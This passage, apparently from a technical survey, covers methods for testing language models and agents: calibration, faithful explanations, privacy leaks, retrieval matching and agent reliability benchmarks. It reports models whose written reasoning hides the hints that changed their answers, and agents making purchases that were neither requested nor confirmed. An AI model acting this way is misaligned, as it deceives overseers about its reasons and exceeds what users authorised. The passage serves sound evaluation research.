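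Logical rules also carry over any mistakes in the facts they start from. Li and colleagues illustrate their negation rule with the statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, a claim they use elsewhere as an example of a hallucination. If such a mistake were in the database, the test would mark correct answers as wrong.

### Claims checked against retrieved text

When a system answers from documents, a test can check the answer against those documents. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adapts MetaQA for this purpose. It splits an answer into claims and generates paraphrases and negations of each. A language model then judges every version against the retrieved passages rather than its own knowledge. The passages should support the paraphrases and contradict the negations.

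The whole answer gets the score of its worst claim. If four claims score 0 and a fifth scores 0.9, the answer scores 0.9. Averaging would give 0.18 and hide the problem.

Sok and colleagues tested 26 versions of MetaRAG on 67 answers about a company's internal documents, 31 of which contained unsupported claims. They reran the most promising versions with five random seeds. The best had an average precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.96, meaning it found 96% of the faulty answers.

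These results probably overstate MetaRAG's performance. Sok and colleagues chose the best versions using the same 67 answers, some of which they had edited to add or remove unsupported details. They also compared MetaRAG only with other versions of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the paraphrases and negations work better than checking each original claim once.

MetaRAG may miss invented details that the documents neither support nor contradict. The judge should answer "not sure" to every version of such a claim, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. Sok and colleagues say in one place that MetaRAG flags answers that score above 0.5, and in another that it flags those that score 0.5 or higher. Only the second rule would catch these details.

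MetaRAG measures agreement with the retrieved text, which is not always the same as factuality. If a manual is out of date, an answer that copies it will pass, while a correct answer from another source may fail. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* also checks separate claims against retrieved text, so it has the same limitation.

### Calibration

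Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is:

|0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20

The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the 95% margin of error on the accuracy is about 9 points. With only ten answers, seven of them right, the evidence would be much weaker, because a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

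A calibration test needs labels because the outputs alone do not show the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model could give the same 100 answers with 90% confidence whether 70 or 90 of them were right, but it would be perfectly calibrated only if 90 were right.

When confidence varies between answers, testers usually group answers with similar confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

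Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Grouping matters because, without it, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the model also gives 100 answers with 50% confidence and gets 70 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are now both 70%, but each group is off by 20 points, so the calibration error is still 0.20.

A metamorphic relation can test without labels whether a model's confidence is coherent. If the model gives a statement a 90% chance of being true and its negation a 40% chance, the total is 130%, so at least one figure must be wrong. But a model that gives 90% to every false statement and 10% to its negation would still pass this test.

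Testers can also estimate confidence from the model's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that rewords a text in several ways, for example by changing the active voice to the passive, and checks how consistently the model assigns the same label. This works for models whose probabilities are hidden, but the resulting estimate needs calibrating too, because a model that consistently gives the same wrong label would get a confidence of nearly 100%.

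*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can give false answers with high certainty. Some of these errors recur across different settings, which is evidence that they are not just random noise. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, but an answer given with high confidence can still be wrong.

Good calibration is also different from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which the table of error detectors shows. A model that gave every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 95% would rank them perfectly, but if half its answers were wrong, it would be badly overconfident.

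### Explanations

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually led to the answer, and it may be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a hiring model shortlists a CV with a man's name but rejects the same CV with a woman's name, and its explanation for the rejection is a lack of experience. Both CVs list the same experience, so the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the name, which changed the decision.

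A tester can look for such omissions in three steps:

1. Ask a question, then ask it again with one factor changed.
2. Keep the cases in which the answer changed.
3. Check whether the explanation mentions the factor.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this method to models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

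These rates count only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option. If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. Some of the 40 answers may have changed by chance, and in those cases the reasoning was not wrong to omit the hint. The Anthropic researchers adjusted their scores for this, and other testers can estimate the number of chance changes by running the original question twice.

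Contradictions can expose unfaithful explanations even when the prompt contains no hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

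Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looked almost perfect in one test and poor in the other. The second test detects a problem only if the answers conflict, so it misses cases where a model gives two compatible answers but omits what influenced them. A low rate of detected problems in one test is not good evidence that a model's explanations are faithful in general.

Mentioning a factor in an explanation doesn't prove that it affected the answer. A model may mention a hint but reach the hinted answer for other reasons. The token counts in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* show that written reasoning can also continue long after the model has reached its answer.

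In a stronger test, the tester edits the model's written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably did not depend on that step. The tester needs a service that shows the full reasoning and lets them replace it, but several commercial services show only a summary. Finding the process that produced the answer requires access to the model's internal states, and the tester must still work out what those states represent.

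### Privacy

Privacy tests cover two problems. A model may repeat private information from its training data, such as a stranger's phone number, or disclose something a user told it in confidence. The same sentence could result from either problem, but testers need different evidence to detect each.

A tester must know what a model was trained on to show that it has repeated training data. A name and phone number in an output may be a real record, or the model may have made them up. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues selected 1,800 outputs from GPT-2 that looked memorised. With help from OpenAI, which had access to the training data, they confirmed that 604 were. A confirmed match is not always a privacy violation, since the text may be a news story or a software licence.

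Developers can make detection easier by planting made-up secrets in the data before training. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured how strongly a model had memorised such a secret by ranking it among all the alternatives of the same form:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

Suppose the planted secret is a random nine-digit number, one of a billion possibilities. If the model assigns it the highest probability, its rank is 1 and its exposure is about 30. If it ranks halfway down the list, its exposure is 1, which is no sign of memorisation. This test requires control over the training data and access to the model's probabilities. It measures only the memorisation of planted secrets, which may appear more or less often than real records.

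To detect a breach of confidence, a tester must know who is allowed to learn what. The tester doesn't need the training data, because the private information is in the prompt or an earlier message. It may be appropriate for an assistant to tell a patient's doctor about a diagnosis, but telling the patient's employer is a breach. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of judgment in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* In contexts where people would not have revealed private information, GPT-4 did so 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, though both models are now old.

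Searching the output for the secret's exact words would miss many breaches. For example, the reply "I can't discuss Sam's treatment" reveals that Sam is having treatment, even though it doesn't name an illness.

Testers can catch these indirect disclosures with a metamorphic relation. They prepare several versions of Sam's private message, which say that Sam has diabetes, has asthma or is healthy. A colleague who has no right to know then asks the assistant to plan a team lunch. The replies should not depend on which version the assistant received. If they differ more between versions than they do when the same version is repeated, Sam's health information has influenced what the colleague sees.

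Even this relation does not always hold. If Sam had told the assistant about a nut allergy so that it could plan the lunch, the menu should change, even though the colleague has no right to know why. The tester then has to decide how much the reply may reveal.

Security tests likewise depend on facts outside the outputs, such as which data and tools a system can reach and who is allowed to use them.

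### Which attributes fit input-output testing

| Attribute | Evidence the tester must supply | Are inputs and outputs then enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Known facts or source documents | Yes, as far as the evidence is complete and correct |
| Calibration | Correct answers | Yes, if the model states its confidence |
| Faithful explanations | A factor whose effect the tester can measure | For finding omitted reasons, but not for confirming the stated ones |
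| Keeping a user's confidence | Rules about who may learn what | Yes, for the situations tested |
| Not repeating training data | The training data, or secrets planted in it | For showing that a leak occurred, but not for ruling one out |

Input-output testing therefore suits factuality, calibration and the confidentiality of what users share, although preparing the evidence can take more work than running the tests. Ruling out leaks of training data is harder, because even a tester with access to both the data and the model's internals cannot try every prompt. But that access does let the tester choose the records whose leak would do the most harm and measure how strongly the model has memorised them.

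## Tests of conversations, retrieval systems and agents

Most of the tests so far send a model one text and judge one reply. This approach stops working when the model is part of a larger system. A chatbot's answer depends on earlier turns of the conversation. A retrieval system looks up documents before the model replies, and may pick the wrong ones. An agent acts through tools, such as a booking website, and the user cares more about what it did than about its final message.

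Testers have to adapt both the input change and the output comparison in a metamorphic relation for conversations and agents. Moving a question to a different point in a conversation can change its meaning even if the wording stays the same. A similarity score for two replies can't show whether two agents spent the same amount of money.

### Conversations

Suppose a user asks a chatbot three questions about a story: "Who won the race?", "How old is he?" and "Who came second?" Changing the sequence affects the question about age in different ways:

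| Change | New sequence | Should the answer about age change? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder | Who won the race? Who came second? How old is he? | Yes, "he" is now the runner-up |
| Remove | How old is he? Who came second? | Yes, "he" could be anyone |
| Repeat | Who won the race? Who won the race? How old is he? Who came second? | No |

*MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) automated these three changes and four combinations of them. For single texts, the tester usually decides in advance whether a perturbation preserves the meaning. A single reordering of a conversation can preserve the meaning of some questions and change the meaning of others, so MORTAR has to check each question separately.

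To do this, a language model rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own, for example as "How old is Alex?" in the original sequence and "How old is Bob?" in the new one. MORTAR averages the similarity of the two rewritten questions and the similarity of the answers to them. If the average is at least 0.8, it treats the two contexts as equivalent. Four relations then apply:

- In an equivalent context, the answer should match the expected one.
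- In a changed context, the answer should differ from the expected one.
- Answers to the same question in several equivalent contexts should match one another.
- An answer from an equivalent context should differ from any answer from a changed context.

The expected answers come from CoQA, a dataset of conversations in which people answered questions about short texts. The first two relations therefore need an answer key, although MORTAR is meant to reduce the need for one. MORTAR found 53% fewer violations on average without the first relation.

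MORTAR's context check was fairly accurate. Its published error rates imply that it matched human labels on 130 of 141 questions and identified 19 of the 25 changed contexts. When Guo and colleagues asked the same language model directly whether the context had changed, it identified only one of the 25. But five of the 24 contexts that MORTAR classed as changed were equivalent, so the test wrongly required a different answer in about a fifth of these cases. Even when the context has changed, the right answer may be the same, for example if Alex and Bob are the same age.

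Guo and colleagues tested eight systems on 500 conversations containing 7,983 questions. GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, answered 5.8% of the original questions wrongly and violated 20.7% of MORTAR's checks. Across all eight systems, the violation rate was 30%, compared with 26% for four of METAL's perturbations applied to the same conversations. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the violations and judged 76% of MORTAR's and 61% of METAL's to be genuine. The counting rule raised both figures, because a violation counted as a false alarm only if both judges agreed that the answer was acceptable. Some of the violations judged genuine were only overlong replies.

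Surprisingly, removing the second relation eliminated more violations for GPT-5 (5,036) than for the smallest model (2,485), which has half a billion parameters. Guo and colleagues suggest that large models may struggle with complicated changes of context. Errors in the context check could also explain part of the difference. If MORTAR wrongly classifies a context as changed, a strong model violates the relation by giving the correct original answer, while a weak model that gives a wrong answer passes.

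MORTAR covers only factual questions with a single right answer, which excludes most advice and casual conversation. Zheng and colleagues describe another tool, Sensei, that simulates users and lets testers write their own relations between turns.

### Retrieval systems

A retrieval system can fail when it searches or when it writes the answer. MetaRAG tests the answer against the retrieved text, and the fairness study by Oliveira and colleagues showed that a demographic description can change what the search returns. *MeTMaP* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the search matches texts by meaning rather than wording, which is a more basic requirement.

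Many systems search by converting each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should have vectors that are close together, so the system returns the stored text whose vector is closest to that of the query. MeTMaP tests this with sets of three sentences:

| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Base | "I appreciate it, that is good to know." |
| Same meaning, different wording | "It is a pleasure to know that." |
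| Different meaning, similar wording | "I do not appreciate it, that is good to know." |

The relation is:

distance(base, same meaning) < distance(base, different meaning)

If the base sentence is closer to the one with "not", the system has made a false match. Six of MeTMaP's eight relations change the meaning by swapping two words, replacing an object, replacing an action, adding a negation, deleting words or changing a number. The other two use translation errors and faulty inferences.

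Wang and colleagues built 5,000 triplets for each relation and tested 203 search methods, which combined 29 vector-producing models with seven distance measures. The best method chose the right sentence in 41.51% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 120 methods did so in less than 20%. Scores were this low because the researchers designed the triplets so that similar wording favoured the wrong sentence. When the wrong option also had very different wording, 177 of the methods scored above 95%.

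Models that read both sentences together did much better on the triplets, with a top score of 89%. They are slower for search because they must compare the query with each stored text separately, whereas a system can calculate the vectors of stored texts in advance. A common compromise is to use vectors to find a shortlist and a slower model to reorder it.

Some triplets were faulty. Human annotators agreed with the intended meanings in about 94% of a sample of 800. The relation that deletes words is also debatable, because removing "In 2012" from a sentence about a sports season makes it less specific without contradicting the original. These problems are too small to explain the low scores. However, the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

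The harm from a false match depends on how the system uses the result. Some systems store answers and reuse them for similar questions. If such a system matches "Can I take this medicine with alcohol?" to "Can I take this medicine without alcohol?", the user may get dangerous advice. A false match is less risky in a system that retrieves background passages, because a passage that contradicts the query may be what the user needs, and the model can still interpret it correctly. MeTMaP's triplets therefore test answer reuse better than document search.

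### Agents and end-state equivalence

Consider a task from *ReliabilityBench*, a set of tests for agents. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January for Bob. Two flights are available, at $300 and $500. The table shows three possible runs through a booking website:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route through the site | Searches by date, sorts by price, books | Opens the airline's page, holds a seat, confirms | Same as run 1 |
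| Closing message | "Bob is booked on the $300 flight." | "All done, the Paris trip is confirmed!" | "Bob is booked on the $300 flight." |
| Bob's booking | $300 flight, confirmed | $300 flight, confirmed | $300 flight, confirmed |
| Other purchases | None | None | $20 travel insurance |

A comparison of the messages could count run 2 as a violation, although it achieved the same result as run 1. The same comparison would pass run 3, in which the agent bought insurance nobody had requested.

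*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore compares agents by end state, meaning the contents of the calendar, order book or other records after the agent has finished. Two runs are equivalent if both end states meet the goal, whatever the agent wrote or did along the way. This deals with run 2 but not necessarily with run 3. The travel check Gupta describes tests only whether the right flight is confirmed for the right passenger, so it would miss the insurance.

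A stricter check compares the records before and after the run and accounts for every change:

required changes ⊆ actual changes ⊆ required changes ∪ permitted changes

The first half means that the agent did everything it had to do, and the second means that it did nothing else that matters. The required changes are Bob's booking and a payment of $300. The permitted changes include a new booking reference and an entry in the site's search log, which will differ between runs. Run 3 fails because the insurance is neither required nor permitted.

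Even this check misses harm that doesn't appear in the records, such as an agent sending Bob's passport number to the wrong website. Detecting that harm requires a log of the agent's actions. Unwanted purchases are also a practical concern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

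#### Repeated runs, changed instructions and tool faults

Gupta tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The tests varied three conditions:

- The agent attempted each task twice, and the main measure was how often both attempts succeeded.
- Some instructions had synonyms, different date formats or a new order. Others also had irrelevant details, paraphrasing or a correction partway through.
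- Some tools failed on purpose, for example by timing out, refusing further requests or returning incomplete data.

Requiring every attempt to succeed is a demanding standard. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row only 43% of the time. But an agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth scores 90% however many times it runs. Both agents would average 90% if each task were run once, so distinguishing them takes repeated runs.

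Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original instructions and 88.1% with the more heavily changed ones. Each condition had 160 runs, so the difference is 14 runs, spread over only 20 tasks. The evidence on tool faults is weaker still. Gupta concludes that refused requests did the most damage, with a success rate of 93.75%, compared with 98.75% for timeouts. Each rate comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four runs.

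Both models tested in ReliabilityBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticises the benchmark for using only short tasks, and notes that almost all agent benchmarks use tasks a person could finish in minutes. An agent that works for hours has many more chances to make a mistake and then build on it.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Agents vary between runs, so one success or failure is weak evidence of how reliable they are. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to the usual pass and fail. The tester sets a minimum success rate, runs the agent several times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

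Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs:

| Successful runs | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An ordinary test would have passed the agent after 50 runs, even though its true success rate could still have been below 80%. When a result is inconclusive, the developer runs more tests or asks a person to decide.

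Two hundred runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would put this one test at $1,000 to $3,000. One way to save money is to check the evidence after each run and stop once it is strong enough. By the standard formula, telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one in this way takes about 54 runs on average, roughly half as many as a test of fixed size. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for an agent whose true rate is 80%, but the formula does not produce that figure.)

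AgentAssay also includes metamorphic relations for agents. Listing an agent's tools in a different order should not affect the result of a task with a clear solution, and asking the agent to tidy a file it has already tidied should change nothing. Testers can use the same three verdicts to judge how often such a relation holds.

### Agents that succeed wastefully

An agent may book the right flight after four tool calls or after forty. Both runs end in the same state, so a test of wasted effort has to measure steps, tokens, time or money. The simplest method is to set a limit. For example, one of AgentAssay's sample tests gives a support agent the message "My payment failed" and requires it to choose the billing department within five steps.

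A fixed limit is hard to choose for an unfamiliar task, so AgentAssay can instead compare a new version of an agent with an old one. It summarises each run as a set of numbers covering the tools the agent used, the number of steps, the length of the output, any errors and the cost. Bhardwaj calls this set a behavioural fingerprint. In Bhardwaj's experiments, fingerprints had an 86% chance of detecting a change in behaviour that success rates never revealed. A changed fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean the new version is worse. It may complete the task in fewer steps, so someone still has to check whether the numbers rose or fell.

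Tests can also check whether an agent's plan is the best one available. Zheng and colleagues describe NoD-DGMT, a metamorphic test of agents that plan physical actions in a simulated environment. It changes positions, actions, conditions or scenes in ways that should not affect whether a plan is optimal. An agent can therefore fail the test by taking a needlessly long route, even if it completes the task.

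Prices complicate comparisons of cost here too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash used almost the same number of tokens in ReliabilityBench, about 1.19 million each, but Gupta reports that GPT-4o cost 82 times as much. (The listed prices per token differ only 33-fold, so that ratio may be too high.)

### Reliability measures for current agents

The broadest of these studies is the one by Rabanser and colleagues, who looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. They divided the reliability of agents into four dimensions with 12 measures:

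| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in their outcome, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | Success after tool faults, after changes to data formats or tools, and after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, ability to rank successes above failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

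They tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times.

For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

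Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Outcome consistency remained low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which would make their runs vary more.

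Most agents handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. The robustness scores may not show the full effect, because they compare overall accuracy before and after the change, not the results for each task.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA, agents became no better at telling their successes from their failures. They also reported their confidence only after finishing a task, which is too late to stop an agent from making a payment it is unsure about.

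Newer models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall score because an average can hide rare, severe failures. An agent that causes serious harm in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99 for safety.

Errors in the benchmarks can distort such results. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key. When the key was wrong, agents that had confidently solved the task looked overconfident. Their calibration scores improved after Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks.

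### Which attributes have tests for agents

Robustness and repeatability have the best coverage, and the other attributes have much less:

| Attribute | What the tests measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Outcomes, actions and costs over repeated runs | Tasks that take hours |
| Robustness | Rewording, tool faults, changed data formats | Deliberate attacks |
| Efficiency | Steps, tokens, time and cost | How much work a task really needs |
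| Calibration | Confidence after the task | Confidence before an irreversible action |
| Safety | Broken rules and their severity | Tasks outside customer service |
| Fairness | None | Any comparison of actions between groups |

These reliability studies do not test deliberate attacks, though other researchers do test whether hidden instructions can mislead agents. The efficiency measure used by Rabanser and colleagues covers only how much an agent's use of resources varies between runs, so an agent that needs 400 tool calls for a simple booking every time would get a perfect score.

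None of the three agent frameworks tests fairness. The fairness studies that Zheng and colleagues discuss cover written answers, retrieval and images, but not agents' actions. Their survey covers only metamorphic testing, so other kinds of fairness tests for agents may exist. The hiring study by Seshadri and colleagues comes close to testing an agent's fairness because a shortlist is a decision about people, but its models ranked CVs and did not act through tools.

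A fairness test of a refund agent could keep the complaint and order fixed and change only the customer's name. Comparing end states would show whether one group received smaller refunds. The test would also need to compare the agent's actions, because both customers might get their money even though the agent made one of them prove their identity twice.

Cost may be one reason such tests are rare. Detecting a rise in violations from 30% to 35% takes about 5,480 runs by the earlier calculation. At $5 a run, the lower end of Bhardwaj's estimate, a single comparison between two groups would cost about $27,000.

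## What a framework needs to take in new attributes and tasks

METAL tests 21 attribute-task pairs, and Hyun and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they planned to extend it to more attributes and tasks. Two hypothetical extensions show how much would have to change. The first adds an attribute, calibration, to METAL's existing sentiment analysis task. The second adds a task, booking a flight.

### Adding calibration

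METAL's definition of a language model allows only text as output:

M : Text × Text → Text

In sentiment analysis, the output is a label such as "positive". A calibration test also needs the model's confidence. The tester could ask for it in the instruction and get back "positive, 90%", but METAL's exact comparison would then treat "positive, 90%" and "positive, 88%" as different labels. The output also has no field for the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The framework therefore needs an output with two fields, an answer a and a confidence c.

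The correct label is missing too, because none of METAL's parts holds an answer key. Each input needs a reference answer y.

Even with both additions, the templates can't express calibration, because a single answer is neither well nor badly calibrated. If a model is 90% confident and wrong, this may simply be the one case in ten. METAL's set templates do cover several outputs, but they check each one separately against the source output. Calibration needs one number from runs on many different inputs:

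|share of runs in which a = y − average of c| ≤ α

Here α is the largest gap the tester accepts. The version that groups answers by confidence needs the same three additions.

The tester can then use METAL's perturbations again. Suppose a model labels 200 reviews with an average confidence of 85% and gets 75% right, a gap of 10 points. The tester swaps letters in the same reviews. If accuracy drops to 60% but average confidence only to 83%, the gap has grown to 23 points, so the typos have made the model more overconfident. METAL's robustness test would show only that some labels had changed.

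### Adding a booking agent

The result of a booking is a change in a database, so text is the wrong output type here as well. Gupta defines an agent's task by a description, an initial state S₀, a set of tools, and a verifier v that returns 1 if the final state meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. For a reworded request, the usual relation is:

v(S₀, S) = v(S₀, S′)

S is the final state after the original request, and S′ is the final state after the reworded one. This is METAL's equivalence template, applied to verdicts on states instead of texts. As written, it also holds when both bookings fail, since 0 = 0. To test that the bookings work, a tester has to require that both verdicts equal 1.

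The framework must also restore the initial state before every run. In Gupta's example, the cheapest flight has ten seats left. After the source run, it has nine and Bob already has a ticket, so an agent that started the next run from that state might sensibly refuse to book another. METAL starts a new session for each request, which clears the model's memory but would not undo the booking.

Perturbations also need a wider definition. In METAL, a perturbation turns one text into another, so it can reword the request but can't make a tool fail. Gupta produced tool faults by putting a wrapper around each tool. At the medium setting, the wrapper is meant to disrupt 17.5% of calls.

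Some rewordings also depend on the state. One of Gupta's replaces a date with a relative expression such as "tomorrow", which keeps the meaning only if the agent's clock shows the day before the flight. A function that receives only the text cannot check the clock.

### The parts of an extensible framework

The restriction to text comes from METAL, not from metamorphic testing. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation over any number of inputs and outputs, which can be of any kind. Adding a place for outside evidence, e, gives a form that covers both extensions:

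R(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ, e)

Here each x is an input and each y is an output. If e is an answer key, R is not strictly a metamorphic relation, but a framework can run it the same way.

The two extensions and the earlier tests together call for seven parts:

| Part | What it provides | Tests that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of any type | Labels, confidence, databases and action logs as well as text | Calibration, agents |
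| Outside evidence | Answer keys, source documents, rules about who may learn what | Factuality, privacy |
| Relations over sets of runs | One result from many outputs | Calibration, repeatability, group fairness |
| Replaceable comparators with measured error | A decision on whether outputs match, and how often that decision is wrong | Summaries, open-ended answers |
| Conditions of use | The tasks and inputs for which a relation holds | Fairness in medical advice |
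| Validity check for perturbations | Rejection of inputs that changed more than intended | Typos, antonyms, edits to code |
| Record of untested pairs | Each attribute-task pair without a test, and the reason | Any claim about coverage |

Measuring a comparator's error lets the tester correct a violation rate. Suppose people label a sample of output pairs, and the comparator wrongly flags a share f of the matching pairs and correctly flags a share s of the differing ones. Then:

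corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

If the observed rate is 18%, f is 10% and s is 90%, the corrected rate is 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. A framework that lets users change the comparator should therefore record f and s along with each violation rate.

Perturbations need checking even when they come from a published collection. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of tools that detect defects in code, which found that many publicly shared transformations meant to preserve a program's behavior actually changed it. They also describe MTF, a framework for testing web services built on language models. A validation study of MTF found that the quality of its perturbations and comparators varied substantially between languages. Testers therefore need to recheck a perturbation before using it for a new task or language.

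The record of untested pairs should state why each one is untested, because different gaps need different fixes. HELM has no toxicity tests for multiple-choice questions and would need a different task to fill that gap, while METAL has no fairness test for summaries and would need a suitable relation.

### What four frameworks let a user replace

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework, developed with Meridian Labs, that divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset supplies the inputs and targets, a solver produces an answer, and a scorer judges it. The solver can be a single request to a model or an agent that uses tools over many steps. The table compares this design with those of METAL, LLMorph and HELM:

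| | METAL | LLMorph | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Replaceable | Replaceable, with a code change if it doesn't use OpenAI's interface | Replaceable | Replaceable, with over 20 providers built in |
| Task | New prompt and evaluation code | New prompt in the settings files | New test data | New dataset or solver |
| Perturbation | New function | New function or prompt | Built-in set for robustness and fairness | User writes it |
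| Oracle | Five templates | Comparison function for each relation | Metrics, mostly with reference answers | Any scorer |
| Outside evidence | None | None | Reference answers | Target, plus anything the scorer can reach |
| Outputs it can judge | Text and response time | Text, and numbers or sets taken from it | Text and probabilities | Text, numbers, lists and the state of a sandbox |

The claims made for each framework go further than its developers have demonstrated. Hyun and colleagues call METAL's approach highly extendable, but their later work added no attribute. It applied METAL's relations to newer models and combined its perturbations. Cho and colleagues object that adding tasks and relations to METAL is not easy and that users can't choose which relations to run. They are promoting a competing tool, but they also point out that METAL is a single Jupyter notebook, a format better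 suited to showing an experiment than to building on it.

A user adds a task to LLMorph by editing two settings files. A new relation needs an input transformation and an output comparison, and can include conditions that the inputs and outputs must meet. LLMorph reports a failed condition separately from a violation, so an unsuitable input doesn't count as a fault. Its developers have demonstrated 36 relations on four tasks. Adding some of the other 155 relations in their catalogue, especially for tasks LLMorph doesn't yet support, would be a good test of their claim that it is easy to extend.

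HELM measures calibration, so it already handles probabilities and answer keys. To test the robustness of summaries as METAL does, it would need a new metric that takes the outputs for the original and the perturbed article together.

Both extensions fit Inspect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers*, a scorer receives the final state of one sample and its target, and can return several named values. For calibration, it could return, for example, 1 for a correct answer and 0.9 for the confidence. A custom metric could then calculate the gap over all samples. For the booking task, the scorer could read the order book in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent worked.

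Metamorphic relations take more work to test in Inspect because a scorer receives one sample at a time. The user can write a solver that runs the source and follow-up inputs within one sample, or a metric that matches up separate samples afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* explains that Inspect by default averages the scores from repeated runs of each sample before it calculates most metrics. A repeatability metric therefore has to request the separate scores, because averaging removes the variation between runs.

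Inspect can also measure how far several judges agree, which is useful when the comparator is a language model. But judges can agree because they make the same mistake, and checking for that still requires human labels.

Inspect has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, including tasks for agents, which shows that it can take in new tasks. The number of evaluations doesn't show how many quality attributes they test. Inspect's scores also don't record which pairs are untested. If a scorer returns nothing because a sample is outside its scope, Inspect leaves the sample out of both the scores and the count of unscored samples. This is sensible for calculating a score, but the user has to record the gap elsewhere.

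Inspect therefore places the fewest limits on outputs and evidence, but users must supply their own perturbations and relations. LLMorph provides both, but only for text.

### The cost of full coverage

Even a framework with all seven parts would be expensive to run on every pair. Testing eight attributes on 12 tasks, with ten perturbations, 100 inputs and five repeats, takes:

8 × 12 × 10 × 100 × 5 = 480,000 perturbed runs per model

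The source inputs add 6,000 runs if all the attributes share them. The total is roughly seven to eleven times the size of METAL's experiment, which Hyun and colleagues have estimated at both 67,800 and 42,000 requests per model. This total is a minimum, since 100 inputs are too few to detect small differences.

For short texts, the fees are manageable. METAL's requests averaged about 460 input tokens and 460 output tokens. At the late-2024 GPT-4o prices that Gupta lists, 480,000 such requests would cost about $2,800.

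If one of the 12 tasks is an agent task, it accounts for 40,000 of the runs. Gupta's short simulated tasks cost about two cents each with GPT-4o, and at that price the 40,000 runs would cost about $800. At $5 a run, the lower end of Bhardwaj's estimate for complex agents, they would cost $200,000.

Paying people to review violations can cost more than the fees. If 18% of the runs ended in violations, the average rate in the LLMorph experiment, there would be 86,400 to review, which would take 1,440 hours at one minute each. Reviewing a random sample from each attribute-task pair would be much quicker and would still give an estimate of the false alarms.

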